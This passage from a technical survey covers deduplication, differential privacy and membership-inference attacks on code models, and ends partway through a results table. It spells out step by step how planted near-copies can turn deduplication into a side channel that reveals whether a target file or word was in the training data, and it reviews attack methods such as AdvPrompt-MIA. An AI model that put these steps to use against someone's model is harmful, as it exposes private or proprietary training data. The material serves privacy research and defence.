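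Versions of a file can also become too different for deduplication to group them together. In ten mature projects, deduplication reduced the median source file from 44 versions to 2 at a similarity threshold of 0.7, and to 7 or 8 at 0.9. Chopra estimates that about three-quarters of the later versions that contain a bug fix are similar enough to the repaired file to fall into its family. The others would form their own families, and deduplication keeps one version from each family. After deduplicating a corpus, a developer can therefore expect k to be smaller, but can't assume that it is 1.

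### Copies and leakage

Researchers have good evidence that deduplication reduces leakage from ordinary text models. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on web pages without differential privacy. A model generated a passage that occurred ten times in its training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once.

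One model was trained on a web corpus, and another of the same size was trained on the same corpus without its exact repeats. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character training passages and the second reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

The effect on membership inference was more mixed. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which passages of a model's generated text came from its training data. For passages with many copies, the best attack had an AUC of up to 0.90. For passages that occurred once, all three attacks were close to guessing. But a small share of those single passages was still quite exposed, since the best attack caught 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would catch 0.1%.

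On the model trained without repeats, the AUC of one attack fell from 0.76 to 0.67, and that of another from 0.86 to 0.68. The AUC of the third, which compares the model with a second language model, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few passages the deduplicated model still reproduces may be unusual, and so easier to recognise.

They counted only exact repeats and did not test source code. They also point out that near-copies can together have a large effect on a model even under a strong privacy guarantee, and conclude that deduplication is still necessary with differential privacy. The repeated passages that VaultGemma reproduced support this conclusion.

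In a simple case, deduplicating first strengthens the guarantee. If a company deletes 39 of 40 copies of a function before training the detector, the datasets with and without the function differ by one training record, so the relevant μ is 0.59 instead of 40 × 0.59, or about 24. This assumes that deleting copies of one function doesn't affect any other record, which is not always true.

### One record can decide whether others stay

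Deduplication compares files with one another, so adding one file to the raw corpus can change which other files remain. The proof for DP-SGD does not cover this effect.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, turned this into an attack. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and a popular deduplication program that treats two images as copies if its similarity score is at least 0.9. The attacker has one target photograph and wants to know whether it was in the collection. The attack goes as follows:

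1. The attacker makes altered versions of the target. Each is similar enough to the target to count as its copy, but no two altered versions are similar enough to count as copies of each other.
2. The attacker gives them all the same wrong label, adds a small checkerboard pattern that makes them easy to memorise, and gets them into the raw data.
3. If the target is absent, the program finds no copies and keeps all the altered versions. If the target is present, it connects them all, and the program keeps only one image from the whole group.
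4. The attacker asks the finished model to classify the altered versions. If the model has learned the wrong label, they were in the training set, so the target was not.

An attack using eight altered versions of each target identified 96% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% in models trained without differential privacy. LiRA, which does not exploit deduplication, identified 6.5%.

In their attack on DP-SGD, Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 altered versions of one photograph. After deduplication, two raw datasets that differed only in the target produced training sets that differed in 256 records. When the calculated ε for DP-SGD was 1, the attack showed that the true ε for the whole procedure, including deduplication, was at least 7.5. For calculated values of 1.5 and 3, the lower bounds were 17 and 22.

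They trained 128 models, too few to show such values by counting errors alone. Even zero errors in 64 trials could not establish a false-positive rate near e^−22. The figures must therefore depend on an assumption about the shape of the attacker's error curve, such as that it is Gaussian. The violation itself is not in doubt, because a proof for one record does not cover 256.

Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a version for language models, against programs that delete any run of words occurring twice. An attacker who knows all but one word of a sentence plants strings for each possible word. These strings contain overlapping pieces of the completed sentence between two unusual markers, and each guess has its own pair of markers. If the guess is right, the program deletes the pieces as repeats, which leaves the two markers side by side. The model then learns that pair, and the attacker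 identifies the word by finding the pair on which the model has the lowest loss. In code, the unknown word could be a setting in an otherwise standard configuration file.

Output filters that block completions matching the training set raise the same problem, because they use the private data after training, and DP-SGD's proof does not cover that use.

### Could someone plant files in a code corpus?

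The attacker must already have the target file and be able to add data to the corpus. They should also know roughly how the developer deduplicates, although Debenedetti and colleagues found that a 2% error in the similarity threshold weakened the attack only slightly. Many developers also use the same few deduplication programs with default settings, which makes their method easier to guess.

Making suitable files looks easy for code. Suppose the target has 1,000 different shingles. The attacker copies it many times and adds a different piece of unrelated code, worth 300 shingles, to each copy. Each planted file has a similarity of 1,000/1,300, or 0.77, with the target, but two planted files have a similarity of only 1,000/1,600, or 0.63, with each other. With a threshold of 0.7, the planted files form one family if the target is present and remain separate if it is absent.

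MinHash's soft threshold makes the attack harder. With 25 bands of ten numbers, about one in five pairs of planted files would match by chance. Since the program links matches together, a large set would probably end up in one family even without the target, so the attacker would have to use fewer files. A program that checks the actual similarity of each candidate pair, as *Granite Code Models* describes, makes fewer false matches and is therefore easier to exploit.

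Getting the files into a public corpus is not hard either. Anyone can open a GitHub account, and Tu and colleagues started from about 192 million public repositories. They preferred files from repositories with more stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, only when choosing which members of a family to keep, so planted files that matched nothing would stay.

A company's private repositories are much better protected against planted files, and they are also where membership is most likely to be secret. Outsiders can't write to them, but an employee, a contractor or the maintainer of an open-source library that the company vendors could. Few people are in this position, so I expect accidental copies to cause more leakage than planted ones at most companies. Still, differential privacy is a guarantee for every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has partly written. A company that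 deduplicates its private files against one another can no longer claim that guarantee with the accountant's ε.

Without an attacker, removing one file from the raw data usually changes the deduplicated training set very little. Suppose forty files are all close copies of one another and the program keeps the first. If that file is removed, the program keeps the second instead, so the training set swaps one record for an almost identical one. The change is large only when the removed file connects many others that do not match each other, such as a template from which forty teams have built quite different files.

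### A bound that includes deduplication

Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate a privacy guarantee for the whole procedure of non-private deduplication followed by private training. They measure deduplication by the largest number of other records whose treatment can change when one raw record changes, and by how far a single record can move as a result. They treat records as points in a ball of radius 1 and count a deletion as a distance of 1.

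Their deduplication rule keeps the centre of each *good cluster* and deletes the rest. A cluster is all the points within distance η of some centre, and it is good if no other points lie within 3η of that centre. They prove that adding or removing one record then changes what happens to at most p other records, where p is the size of the largest good cluster in any dataset under consideration. If neighbouring datasets differ by a swap, the bound is 2p.

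The training step needs a new property, *smooth Rényi privacy*. It extends ordinary Rényi privacy to pairs of datasets in which every record may differ, as long as the total distance between the datasets is at most τ. Many tiny changes can then cause less privacy loss than one large change.

The proof goes from one processed dataset to the other in two moves. The first changes how the filter treats the records that both datasets have in common, which smooth Rényi privacy covers. The second swaps the one record that differs, which ordinary Rényi privacy covers. Combining them costs a little precision. For orders α of at least 11, the result is

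total(α) ≤ 1.05 · [smooth(2α, τ) + ordinary(2α)],

where τ is the product of the two quantities for the filter. For deduplication, τ = p.

A single release with Gaussian noise has an ordinary Rényi limit of αε²/2, where ε here denotes the strength of the setting and is the same as μ in Gaussian differential privacy. With deduplication first, the limit becomes

1.05 · αε² · (1 + p²).

If the largest cluster has forty members, this is equivalent to multiplying μ by about 58. A simpler calculation gives a factor of 41, because the two processed datasets differ in at most p + 1 records and group privacy for Gaussian noise then gives αε²(p + 1)²/2. The smooth version has no advantage here because a deletion already counts as the largest possible change.

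It does help with a related method that Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf call quantisation, which replaces every member of a cluster with the cluster's average. Each record then moves by at most η, and p² in the formula becomes η²p². But quantisation turns forty similar records into forty identical ones, so it doesn't reduce repetition.

### Whether the assumptions hold for a transformer

Developers of private code models use DP-SGD with random batches, for which Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf give no bound that includes deduplication. Their analysis of random batches works well when the difference between two datasets is spread evenly over all the records, as it is after rescaling a whole dataset, but deduplication concentrates the difference in a few records. They cover gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large model, and a single-pass method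 that requires a convex loss, which a transformer does not have.

Another assumption is that similar records have similar gradients. Distance between programs is hard to define in a way that makes this true. Changing `<` to `<=` alters one token but may turn a safe function into a vulnerable one, so a detector could have very different gradients for the two. The argument for smoothness therefore fails, but clipping still limits how far apart any two gradients can be, which is enough for deduplication.

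The definition of a good cluster also fits code badly. Successive versions of a file form a chain in which neighbours are close but the ends may be far apart. A chain has no clear gap around it, so the rule would often leave the whole chain in place. Programs that link matching files would merge the chain, but the proof for the good-cluster rule doesn't cover their method.

The most serious condition is that p must hold for every dataset the guarantee covers. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf expect p to be small because near-copies usually make up less than a tenth of a text dataset. But the share of near-copies does not limit the size of any one cluster, and that share was about 80% in UltraData-Code. They also describe a dataset whose points all lie near one missing point but not near each other. If the missing point is added, deduplication deletes all the others, so p is as large as the dataset.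 Debenedetti and colleagues used this pattern.

To handle such cases, they suggest first privately testing how many records would have to change before a dataset became dangerous, and refusing to train if the number is too small. They work this out for a dimensionality reduction method, which is another kind of pre-processing. For deduplication, the test would have to account for every file someone might add, including files that do not exist yet.

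A developer who can justify a limit p by other means could use the exact group accounting for DP-SGD from the previous section, with groups of p + 1. Even a small p weakens the guarantee substantially. With p = 4, the vulnerability detector's guarantee is as weak as it is for five copies of a function.

### Removing copies without breaking the guarantee

The problem disappears if the decision to delete a record never depends on another person's or project's private data. The alternatives differ mainly in which copies they leave behind.

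| What the program compares | Copies it can remove | What happens to the accountant's ε |
|---|---|---|
| All private files with one another | Near-copies anywhere in the corpus | It no longer holds for every corpus |
| Files within one repository | Near-copies inside that repository | It holds if the unit of privacy is a repository |
| Each private file with a fixed public corpus | Vendored libraries and forks of public projects | It holds for any unit |

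Deduplicating inside each repository preserves a repository-level guarantee, because removing one repository from the raw data does not change what the program keeps from the others. The developer can also cap the number of copies of each function per repository. If the forty copies of the date-parsing function are spread over sixteen repositories, a cap of one leaves sixteen copies, and group privacy for sixteen repositories is still very weak. A cap across the whole corpus would remove more copies, but it has the same flaw as ordinary deduplication, because whether one project's copy stays would depend on what other projects contain.

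Deduplicating private code only against public code is safe at every level, because whether a function stays depends only on that function and the public collection, which is the same in both datasets that the guarantee compares. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf mention public data as a general way around the problem, but warn that it has to be available and of good quality. This is less of a concern for code than for medical records, since large public corpora of code already exist.

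This filter works well for a vulnerable open-source function that a company has copied into its products. If the filter recognises and deletes the function, fine-tuning reveals nothing about whether the company had it. The model loses little, because its base version was probably trained on the public original. But the filter can't find functions that exist only inside the company, including the proprietary code that the company most wants to protect.

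Instead of deleting successive versions of a file, the developer can treat the file's whole history as one unit of privacy. User-level sampling then gives a file with 139 versions no more influence on a training step than a file with one. Git records which versions belong together, but this link may break when someone renames a file or moves part of it elsewhere.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend ordinary deduplication, because they consider the leakage from repeated data far worse than the risk of their attack. That is reasonable for a company whose repositories outsiders can't write to, provided the company states the accountant's ε as a guarantee for the deduplicated files and not for the original repositories. If it needs a guarantee for the repositories themselves, it can filter against public code, deduplicate within each repository, and use group accounting for the copies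 that remain.

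## Membership attacks on code models trained without privacy

DP-SGD takes extra computation and usually makes a model worse, so a developer needs to know how much an attacker could learn without it. Attacks on completion models and vulnerability detectors trained without added noise have scored anywhere from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Some of the variation comes from how the models were trained, and some from how researchers chose the code they tested.

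*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) notes that NIST counts even membership inference as a breach of training data confidentiality. Grigorenko and colleagues cite the success of such attacks as a reason they trained their completion model with differential privacy.

### Early attacks on completion models

A model usually predicts code from its training set better than similar code from outside it. Gotcha, the attack by Yang and colleagues, detects this difference in the model's completions. Their main target was CodeGPT, a small transformer that they fine-tuned on 12,934 Java files. The attacker can request completions but can't see the weights, and already knows a fifth of the training files. The attacker uses these files to train a substitute model, trains a classifier to recognise how the substitute completes code from its training set, and then applies the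 classifier to the real model.

The non-members came from the dataset's standard test set. Gotcha's AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.58 for an attack that ranks files by perplexity. On five other small models, Gotcha's AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. It worked less well when the substitute had a different architecture from the target.

In *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested an attack called CodeMI on models of very different sizes. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the target's training files, but does train substitute models on similar code. CodeMI uses the rank of each correct token in the model's list of suggestions. In one example, the name `StringIO` ranked first in a file from the training set, but 114th and 6th in a file the model had not seen.

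The next table gives the AUC for each target, using whichever type of substitute model worked better.

| Target model | Source of the non-members | CodeMI | Perplexity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older type of network | Other files from the same collection | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| CodeGPT | GitHub repositories created from 2023 onwards | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion parameters | The same | 0.66 | 0.66 |
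| StarCoder, 15.5 billion parameters | The same | 0.59 | 0.39 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the low scores on the two large models to the models generalising well after a single pass over a huge corpus. The LSTM, which trained for up to twenty passes, predicted 71% of tokens correctly in its training files but only 54% in other files. For CodeGPT, the figures were 77% and 74%. Rare tokens gave the clearest signal. With 20 queries per file, all aimed at rare tokens, CodeMI correctly judged whether a file was in the LSTM's training data 81% of the time, compared with 84% when it used the whole file.

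The large models were the only ones that Wan and colleagues attacked as released, without fine-tuning them on a smaller dataset, so these results do not show that large models are safe. A company that fine-tunes a large model on its own repositories is in a different position, because it may train on the same few thousand files several times.

### Attacks on larger fine-tuned models

*Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* tests an attack called AdvPrompt-MIA on models trained without differential privacy. Its main target was Code Llama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA for five passes over the training data. The attack makes small changes to a prompt that don't affect what the code does, such as renaming a variable. The model's completions tend to stay close to the true one if it trained on the original code, and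 to vary more if it didn't. A classifier learns to recognise this difference.

As with Gotcha, the attacker can only request completions and already knows 20% of the members. The researchers used two sets of programming problems:

- *APPS.* The members were solutions to its 5,000 training problems. The non-members came from 3,765 of its test problems. The AUC was 0.95, with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.14.
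- *HumanEval.* The researchers randomly divided its 164 problems into 82 members and 82 non-members. The AUC was 0.97, but this figure is imprecise because only about 66 members remained for testing.

On the same model, Gotcha's AUC was only 0.56 for APPS and 0.58 for HumanEval. According to the paper, this is because Gotcha's substitute model overfits the few known files and so does not behave like the target.

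AdvPrompt-MIA also worked on four other models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. On APPS, its AUC ranged from 0.81 for WizardCoder to 0.91 for StarCoder2. When the attacker knew only 5% of the members, the AUC for Code Llama was 0.79. An attacker who knew no members could train the classifier on HumanEval and reach an AUC of 0.78 on APPS. A company therefore can't rely on keeping its training files secret to prevent the attack.

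If the true ε were 1, no attack on a record without copies could have an AUC above 0.73, so a proof that ε is at most 1 would rule out results like these. AdvPrompt-MIA is less useful for accusing someone of using a particular file. If 100 of 10,000 snippets were members, then at its APPS rates it would flag 90 members and 1,386 non-members, so about one flag in sixteen would be correct. The main results for all three attacks use AUC and similar overall measures, which don't show how many members an attacker could identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

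Other researchers have tried to detect which code was in the much larger pretraining corpus. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) proposes a syntax-aware method and notes that there has been relatively little research on copyright in models that generate code.

### An attack on vulnerability detectors

Liao and colleagues call their work the first comprehensive study of membership inference against vulnerability detectors. They trained CodeBERT and two older types of neural network on 20,000 synthetic C and C++ functions from a public test suite and 2,000 real ones from the US National Vulnerability Database. They split the functions at random, so members and non-members came from the same sources. The attacker has a separate set of similar functions for training a substitute detector, and knows whether each tested function is really vulnerable.

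The results depended heavily on what the attacker could see.

| What the attack uses | AUC across the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.48–0.52 |
| Raw scores for the two classes | 0.48–0.51 |
| Loss | 0.47–0.78 |
| Raw scores and loss together | 0.99–1.00 |

Liao and colleagues call the loss a key signal of membership and conclude that combining it with the raw scores amplifies the leakage. Adding the loss turns their attack from guessing into an almost perfect one, which is hard to reconcile with how the loss is calculated. It depends only on the two raw scores and the correct label, so an attacker who already has the scores learns only the label from it. For an accurate detector, the correct label is nearly always the class with the higher score, for members and non-members alike, so learning it should not improve the attack this much.

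The losses are also strangely high, with medians around 6 or higher for the two detectors whose values the paper quotes. A detector that always gave both classes a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 6 means that the detector gave the correct class a probability of only 0.25%, yet Liao and colleagues report high accuracy for all their detectors. Their software may have calculated the loss differently for members and non-members, in which case the attack may have detected that difference. I would not rely on the near-perfect scores until someone reproduces them.

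The more believable results, which use only the loss, suggest moderate leakage from some detectors. An attacker who knows the correct label could calculate this loss for any detector that returns probabilities.

As a defence, Liao and colleagues add noise to the detector's outputs and hide the highest raw score, without retraining the model. They report that this lowers the attack's AUC from nearly 1 to below 0.65, while the predicted label stays the same. Unlike DP-SGD, the method has no privacy proof. If the detector draws new noise for every request, an attacker can send the same function many times and average the outputs. Averaging 10,000 outputs would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 10, the highest level they tested, to 0.1.

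### When members and non-members differ in style

An attack's score shows leakage only if members and non-members are otherwise alike. The simplest way to ensure this is to randomly choose which part of a single collection of code to train on. Researchers who attack a released model can't do this because its developer has already chosen the training set. They have to find code they believe was not used in training, and that code often differs from the training code in other ways.

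For three of their four targets, Wan and colleagues used files from repositories that had at least 20 stars and were created in 2023 or later. Newer code may use newer library functions, and popular projects may have tidier code than an average training file. Either difference could affect how well a model predicts a file, whether or not the model trained on it.

The StarCoder results show a sign of this problem. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.39, meaning that the supposed non-members, which were newer files, were usually easier to predict than the members. Training on a file should not make it harder to predict, so the newer files were probably easier for other reasons, such as being more conventional or containing older code that StarCoder had already seen. CodeMI's AUC of 0.59 in this comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much StarCoder leaks.

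Maity, Belbachir and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education*, created a larger difference between members and non-members. They attacked nine general-purpose models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, with a method based on the tokens each model finds least likely. They assumed that Python answers from Stack Overflow had been in the training data. For non-members, they rewrote those answers with a program set to translate a quarter of them into other languages or formats and to give another 40% redundant or deliberately broken logic.

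The AUC ranged from 0.535 for a Mistral model to 0.713 for DistilGPT-2. Maity and colleagues checked that the rewritten code had a very different structure from the originals, and took this as evidence that it was suitable as non-member data. But this difference makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model may assign low probability to broken code even if it was never trained on the original. Maity and colleagues attribute the lower scores of commercial models partly to privacy protections, but those models may instead be better at predicting unusual code.

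If a classifier trained on the code alone, without any output from the model under attack, can separate members from non-members, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to the model's memorisation. Yang and colleagues ran a version of this check when they measured how much each of Gotcha's inputs contributed. Without the model's output, the classifier still caught 65% of members and wrongly flagged 27% of non-members, an advantage of 0.38. It may have recognised projects or coding styles from the training files the attacker already knew.

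That doesn't explain all of Gotcha's success, because the full attack did much better, but it means an AUC of 0.98 can't be attributed entirely to leakage. The APPS test has a similar weakness, since its members and non-members come from the benchmark's separate training and test sets. The random split of HumanEval avoids this problem, so AdvPrompt-MIA's similar score there is better evidence that it detects training.

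### When a non-member has relatives in the training set

Random splitting creates a different problem if the collection contains copies. Suppose a researcher trains a model on a random half of a company's files and uses the rest as non-members. If forty files contain the same date-parsing function, about twenty will be in each half. The researcher will count those in the second half as non-members, although the model was trained on almost the same code.

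Wan and colleagues acknowledge that duplication and code reuse could have biased their results. The AdvPrompt-MIA paper reports finding no exact matches for its benchmark solutions in StarCoder2's public training corpus, but this search would have missed edited copies.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how much such copies matter, using news articles, encyclopedia passages and photographs, not code. They separately controlled whether the exact record was in the training set and whether other members of its near-duplicate family were, which gives four possible worlds.

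| | No relatives in the training set | Relatives in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Record absent | Neither | Relatives only |
| Record present | Record only | Both |

A standard membership test tries to tell whether a record was in the training data, assuming the data contained no other record very similar to it. The attacker sets a threshold so that, say, only 1% of absent records are wrongly flagged under that assumption. The threshold doesn't control the error rate for absent records when the model has seen something very similar.

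In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used 200 families of news articles from CC-News, such as different newspapers' versions of one agency report. They removed exact copies and fine-tuned 128 versions of Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They then ran LiRA, an attack that uses example models to estimate how a model scores each record when it was and was not in the training set. The examples came only from models trained without the other articles in the record's family.

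At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, LiRA labelled 99.70% of the absent records with relatives as members, while the false-positive rate for records without relatives stayed close to 1%. A positive result was about 62 times as likely for a member as for a non-member when the record had no relatives. When relatives were present, it was equally likely for both, so the attacker could not use it to tell whether the exact record was in the training data.

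The 99.70% false-positive rate comes from using a separate threshold for each record. A single threshold for all records gave 61.01%, still far above 1%. Even a modest number of records with relatives could therefore greatly reduce an attack's precision. If 30% of non-members had relatives and their false-positive rate were 99.70%, the overall false-positive rate would be about 31%.

The problem also appeared with other models and attacks:

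- *Other attacks on Pythia.* At a nominal rate of 5%, five other ways of scoring records wrongly flagged between 58% and 98% of absent records with relatives.
- *LoRA.* After LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-2B, a different model, the rate was 37% for records whose closest relative had a similarity below 0.8.
- *Wikipedia text.* With GPT-2 and a nominal rate of 1%, relatives raised the actual rate from 1.4% to 81%.
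- *Paraphrases.* When the relatives had the same meaning as the record but almost no wording in common, the rate on Pythia fell to 10%, against a nominal 5%. In this experiment, the model was mainly reacting to shared wording.

### Deduplication does not remove the problem

Liu and colleagues then deleted all families with a similarity of at least 0.8 and trained Pythia again. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the attack still wrongly flagged 92% of absent records whose closest relative had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% of those whose closest relative had a similarity between 0.7 and 0.8. It even flagged between 66% and 71% of absent records whose closest relatives had been deleted, because less similar relatives remained.

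The similarity threshold of 0.7 that is common for code would remove more related files, but it would leave those with similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and functions pasted into otherwise unrelated files. I therefore expect false matches to remain common after deduplication, although nobody has measured their rate with this design.

An attacker can reduce the errors by including the record's relatives in the training data for the reference models. On CC-News, this version of LiRA caught 64% of members at a measured false-positive rate of 2%. But the attacker has to know most of the relatives. In a test with eight relatives per record and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 70% when the attacker included one relative, 19% with two, and 6% with four. An outsider is unlikely to have half of a record's near-copies in a company's private repositories.

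### Whether the exact record still leaves a trace

Liu and colleagues also asked whether an attacker who knows that the relatives are present can detect the exact record. This compares the two worlds in the right-hand column. The answer depended on the model's training task.

To isolate this effect, they trained GPT-2 on AG-News, a collection of short news texts, once to classify articles by topic and once to predict the next token. Both versions used the same records, families and number of repetitions. With the family present, the AUC for the exact record was 0.53 for classification and 1.00 for language modelling.

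| Experiment | Record, without relatives | Relatives, without the record | Record, with relatives present |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, classification | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| AG-News, language modelling | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, classification | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| CC-News, language modelling | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The contrast between 0.53 and 1.00 on AG-News is less dramatic than it looks, because the classifier revealed little about the exact record even without relatives (AUC 0.61). The relatives were also paraphrases that, unlike typical copied code, shared almost no five-word sequences with the original.

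Experiments on photographs provide better evidence about close copies. When Liu and colleagues added eight slightly altered versions of each target image to the training set, the average advantage of an attack on the exact image fell from 0.55 to 0.11 among the 24 most exposed images.

The researchers' explanation is that a classifier only needs to learn the correct label, so once it has learned this from several near-copies, another copy changes very little. A language model has to predict every token, so each additional copy can make that exact sequence more likely. In another test with GPT-2, the researchers included eight exact copies of a passage in the training set and then added a ninth. An attack could still detect the addition with an advantage of 0.74.

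### What this suggests for code

If the same pattern holds for code, near-copies would affect a vulnerability detector, which is a classifier, differently from a completion model, which is a language model. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not test code.

Suppose a company trains a vulnerability detector on 39 slightly different versions of a function. Adding a fortieth would probably change the detector's outputs very little, so an attack that tests whether that exact version was in the training data might do no better than guessing. The outputs could still reveal that some version of the function was in the training data, which is all an attacker looking for a known vulnerability needs.

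A completion model might reveal both the family and the exact version. But an attacker who doesn't know about the other versions could easily mistake one for another. AdvPrompt-MIA may be especially prone to this error because it looks for completions that stay the same when someone makes small edits to the code. A model trained on several edited versions has already learned from such edits, so it might complete a version missing from its training data as consistently as one it trained on.

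These errors matter most to a programmer who wants to prove that a company trained on a particular file. The model may have learned the code from a fork or from another project that copied it. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors who can't rule out near-copies report only that the model was trained on code from a family of near-copies. Proof about the exact file would have to come from other evidence, such as the training set or access logs.

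### How to test for leakage when code has copies

An attack can score low at detecting exact records and still easily detect their families. In their experiment with photographs, Liu and colleagues increased the number of near-copies from one to sixteen. The advantage for detecting the exact image fell from 0.09 to 0.01, which alone would suggest that the model had become more private, but the advantage for detecting the image's family rose from 0.12 to 0.48.

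On the 24 most exposed images, adding eight near-copies reduced the exact-record advantage to 0.11 while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 90%. DP-SGD at ε = 8 gave an advantage of 0.21 on the same images and an accuracy of 57%. Adding copies looks like the better defence by these numbers, but it protects only the selected images and makes their content easier to detect.

The stated ε limits how well an attacker can detect one exact record when its copies and variants stay in the training data. Only the much weaker group privacy guarantee limits detection of the whole set, so a test on exact records can't show whether DP-SGD protects a function that appears throughout a company's code.

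Randomly splitting individual files into members and non-members can hide the leakage completely. If half the exact copies of a file are members and half are non-members, any attack based on the model's response gives both groups the same scores on average. The attack's AUC for that file will be 0.5, even if the model can reproduce the file from memory.

To test whether a model reveals that it was trained on a family of similar files, a researcher can group the files into families and randomly choose which families to train on. This keeps copies from appearing in both the training and held-out sets and avoids systematic differences in date or style between them. The grouping needs a lower similarity threshold than ordinary deduplication, since articles with a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7 were enough to mislead the attacks on news articles. For code, the grouping should also compare individual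 functions to catch those pasted from one file into another.

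## Experiments with code models fine-tuned under DP-SGD

Four recent studies used DP-SGD to train code-generating models, then tested what information the models leaked about their training data. Grigorenko and colleagues at JetBrains ran a membership inference attack on a completion model. Catal and colleagues at the University of Zurich tried to make six models reproduce their training code. A third group built PrivCode and its successor PrivCode++, in which a small, privately trained model generates synthetic code to train a larger model.

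All three groups report much less leakage with a modest loss of quality. It is harder to tell how much of the reduction in leakage came from the noise.

### A completion model at JetBrains

Grigorenko and colleagues fine-tuned Mellum twice on JetBrains's internal Kotlin repositories. They trained the ordinary version on all 8 million records and the private version, with ε at about 30, on 80,000 of them. They assume an attacker who can see the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to each token and has a copy of the public base model, but can't see the fine-tuned weights.

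| Version of Mellum | Fine-tuning records | Attack AUC | ChrF++ | Judge score | Longest-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | not stated | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8,000,000 | 0.901 | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 30 | 80,000 | 0.606 | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

ChrF++ measures how many short runs of characters and words a completion shares with the correct code. For the judge score, another language model rates each completion from 0 to 1. The longest-match score depends on how many consecutive lines are right.

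The private version achieved 92% of the ordinary version's gain over the original Mellum on ChrF++, and 70% and 73% on the other two measures. Grigorenko and colleagues call the shortfall statistically insignificant. That is reasonable for ChrF++, where the gap is about 0.5 and each score has a reported uncertainty of about 0.35. But the gap in the judge score is 0.023, with uncertainties of only 0.002 and 0.003, and the gap in the longest-match score is also several times its uncertainty.

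The two versions were trained on very different amounts of data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the noise. The private version was trained on each record about once, and a model may memorize little from a single pass even without noise. The researchers do not say how many passes the ordinary version made. But each record also has more influence on a model when the training set is small. A run without noise on the same 80,000 records would have separated these effects from that of the noise, for both the AUC and the quality scores, but the researchers do not report one.

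The choice of test records could also have lowered the AUC. The researchers do not say which attack they used or how they chose members and non-members. If they tested both versions on members drawn from the full 8 million records, about 99% of those "members" would have been missing from the private version's training set, and that alone would have brought the attack close to guessing.

Even if the AUC of 0.606 is sound, it shows only that the true ε is at least 0.43. The proof guarantees that ε is at most 30, a bound that places almost no limit on an attacker. The researchers describe 0.606 as close to a coin flip, but an average over all records can hide a few exposed ones, and they do not report a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

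They also leave out δ, the sampling method and whether they removed duplicate records. With so little noise, the sampling method matters to ε. If the program split the 80,000 records into batches and used each batch once, each record would affect only one step, and training would satisfy μ-Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/0.2746, or about 3.6. At δ = 0.00001 this gives ε ≈ 21.5, provided that removing a record leaves a gap in its batch. The stated ε of 30 must come from another sampling method, a smaller δ or a looser accountant.

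Grigorenko and colleagues say they stopped training at 80,000 records because the privacy budget had run out. But one pass over all 8 million, with the same batch size, noise multiplier and δ, should not need a larger ε, since it would still use each record about once. That would take about a hundred times as much computation, but the result would be much easier to compare with the version trained without DP-SGD. They also tried ε = 4 while searching for good settings but did not publish its scores, so how much a stronger guarantee would lower the scores remains unknown.

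The guarantee covers one training example, a gap and the code around it. If the program made several examples from one file by moving the gap, those examples would share most of their text, and the protection for the whole file would be even weaker than ε = 30.

### Extraction tests on six models

Catal and colleagues included the control missing from the JetBrains study. They fine-tuned each of six models four times on the same data, once without differential privacy and once each at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1. Each run made six passes over the data. The models came from the CodeLlama, CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder families and had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters.

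The data came from 25 popular GitHub repositories that were too new to be in the models' original training sets. After removing exact and near-copies, the researchers had 1,346 Python files with about 2.6 million tokens, and they trained on 80% of these. They sampled records independently, as the proof requires, and set δ to one divided by the number of records. This is a loose choice, because a program that published one training record at random would also meet it.

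To measure memorisation, the researchers took 3,000 passages of 100 tokens from the training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens and generated five attempts at the other 50. An attempt counted as a copy if it was exact or "fuzzy", meaning that it scored above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two pieces of code. They then discarded every passage that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

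At ε = 1 and ε = 0.1, the six models memorised significantly less than without differential privacy (p = 0.031). If the test was two-sided, as is usual, this p-value is possible with six models only if all six memorised less. Even at ε = 10, memorisation fell sharply on average, and the three private settings did not differ significantly from one another.

The reduction varied with the type of code.

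| Type of passage | Approximate number tested | Fall in memorisation at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence text | 21 | about 70% |
| Import statements | 307 | about 100% |
| Control flow, such as loops and conditions | 432 | about 20% |

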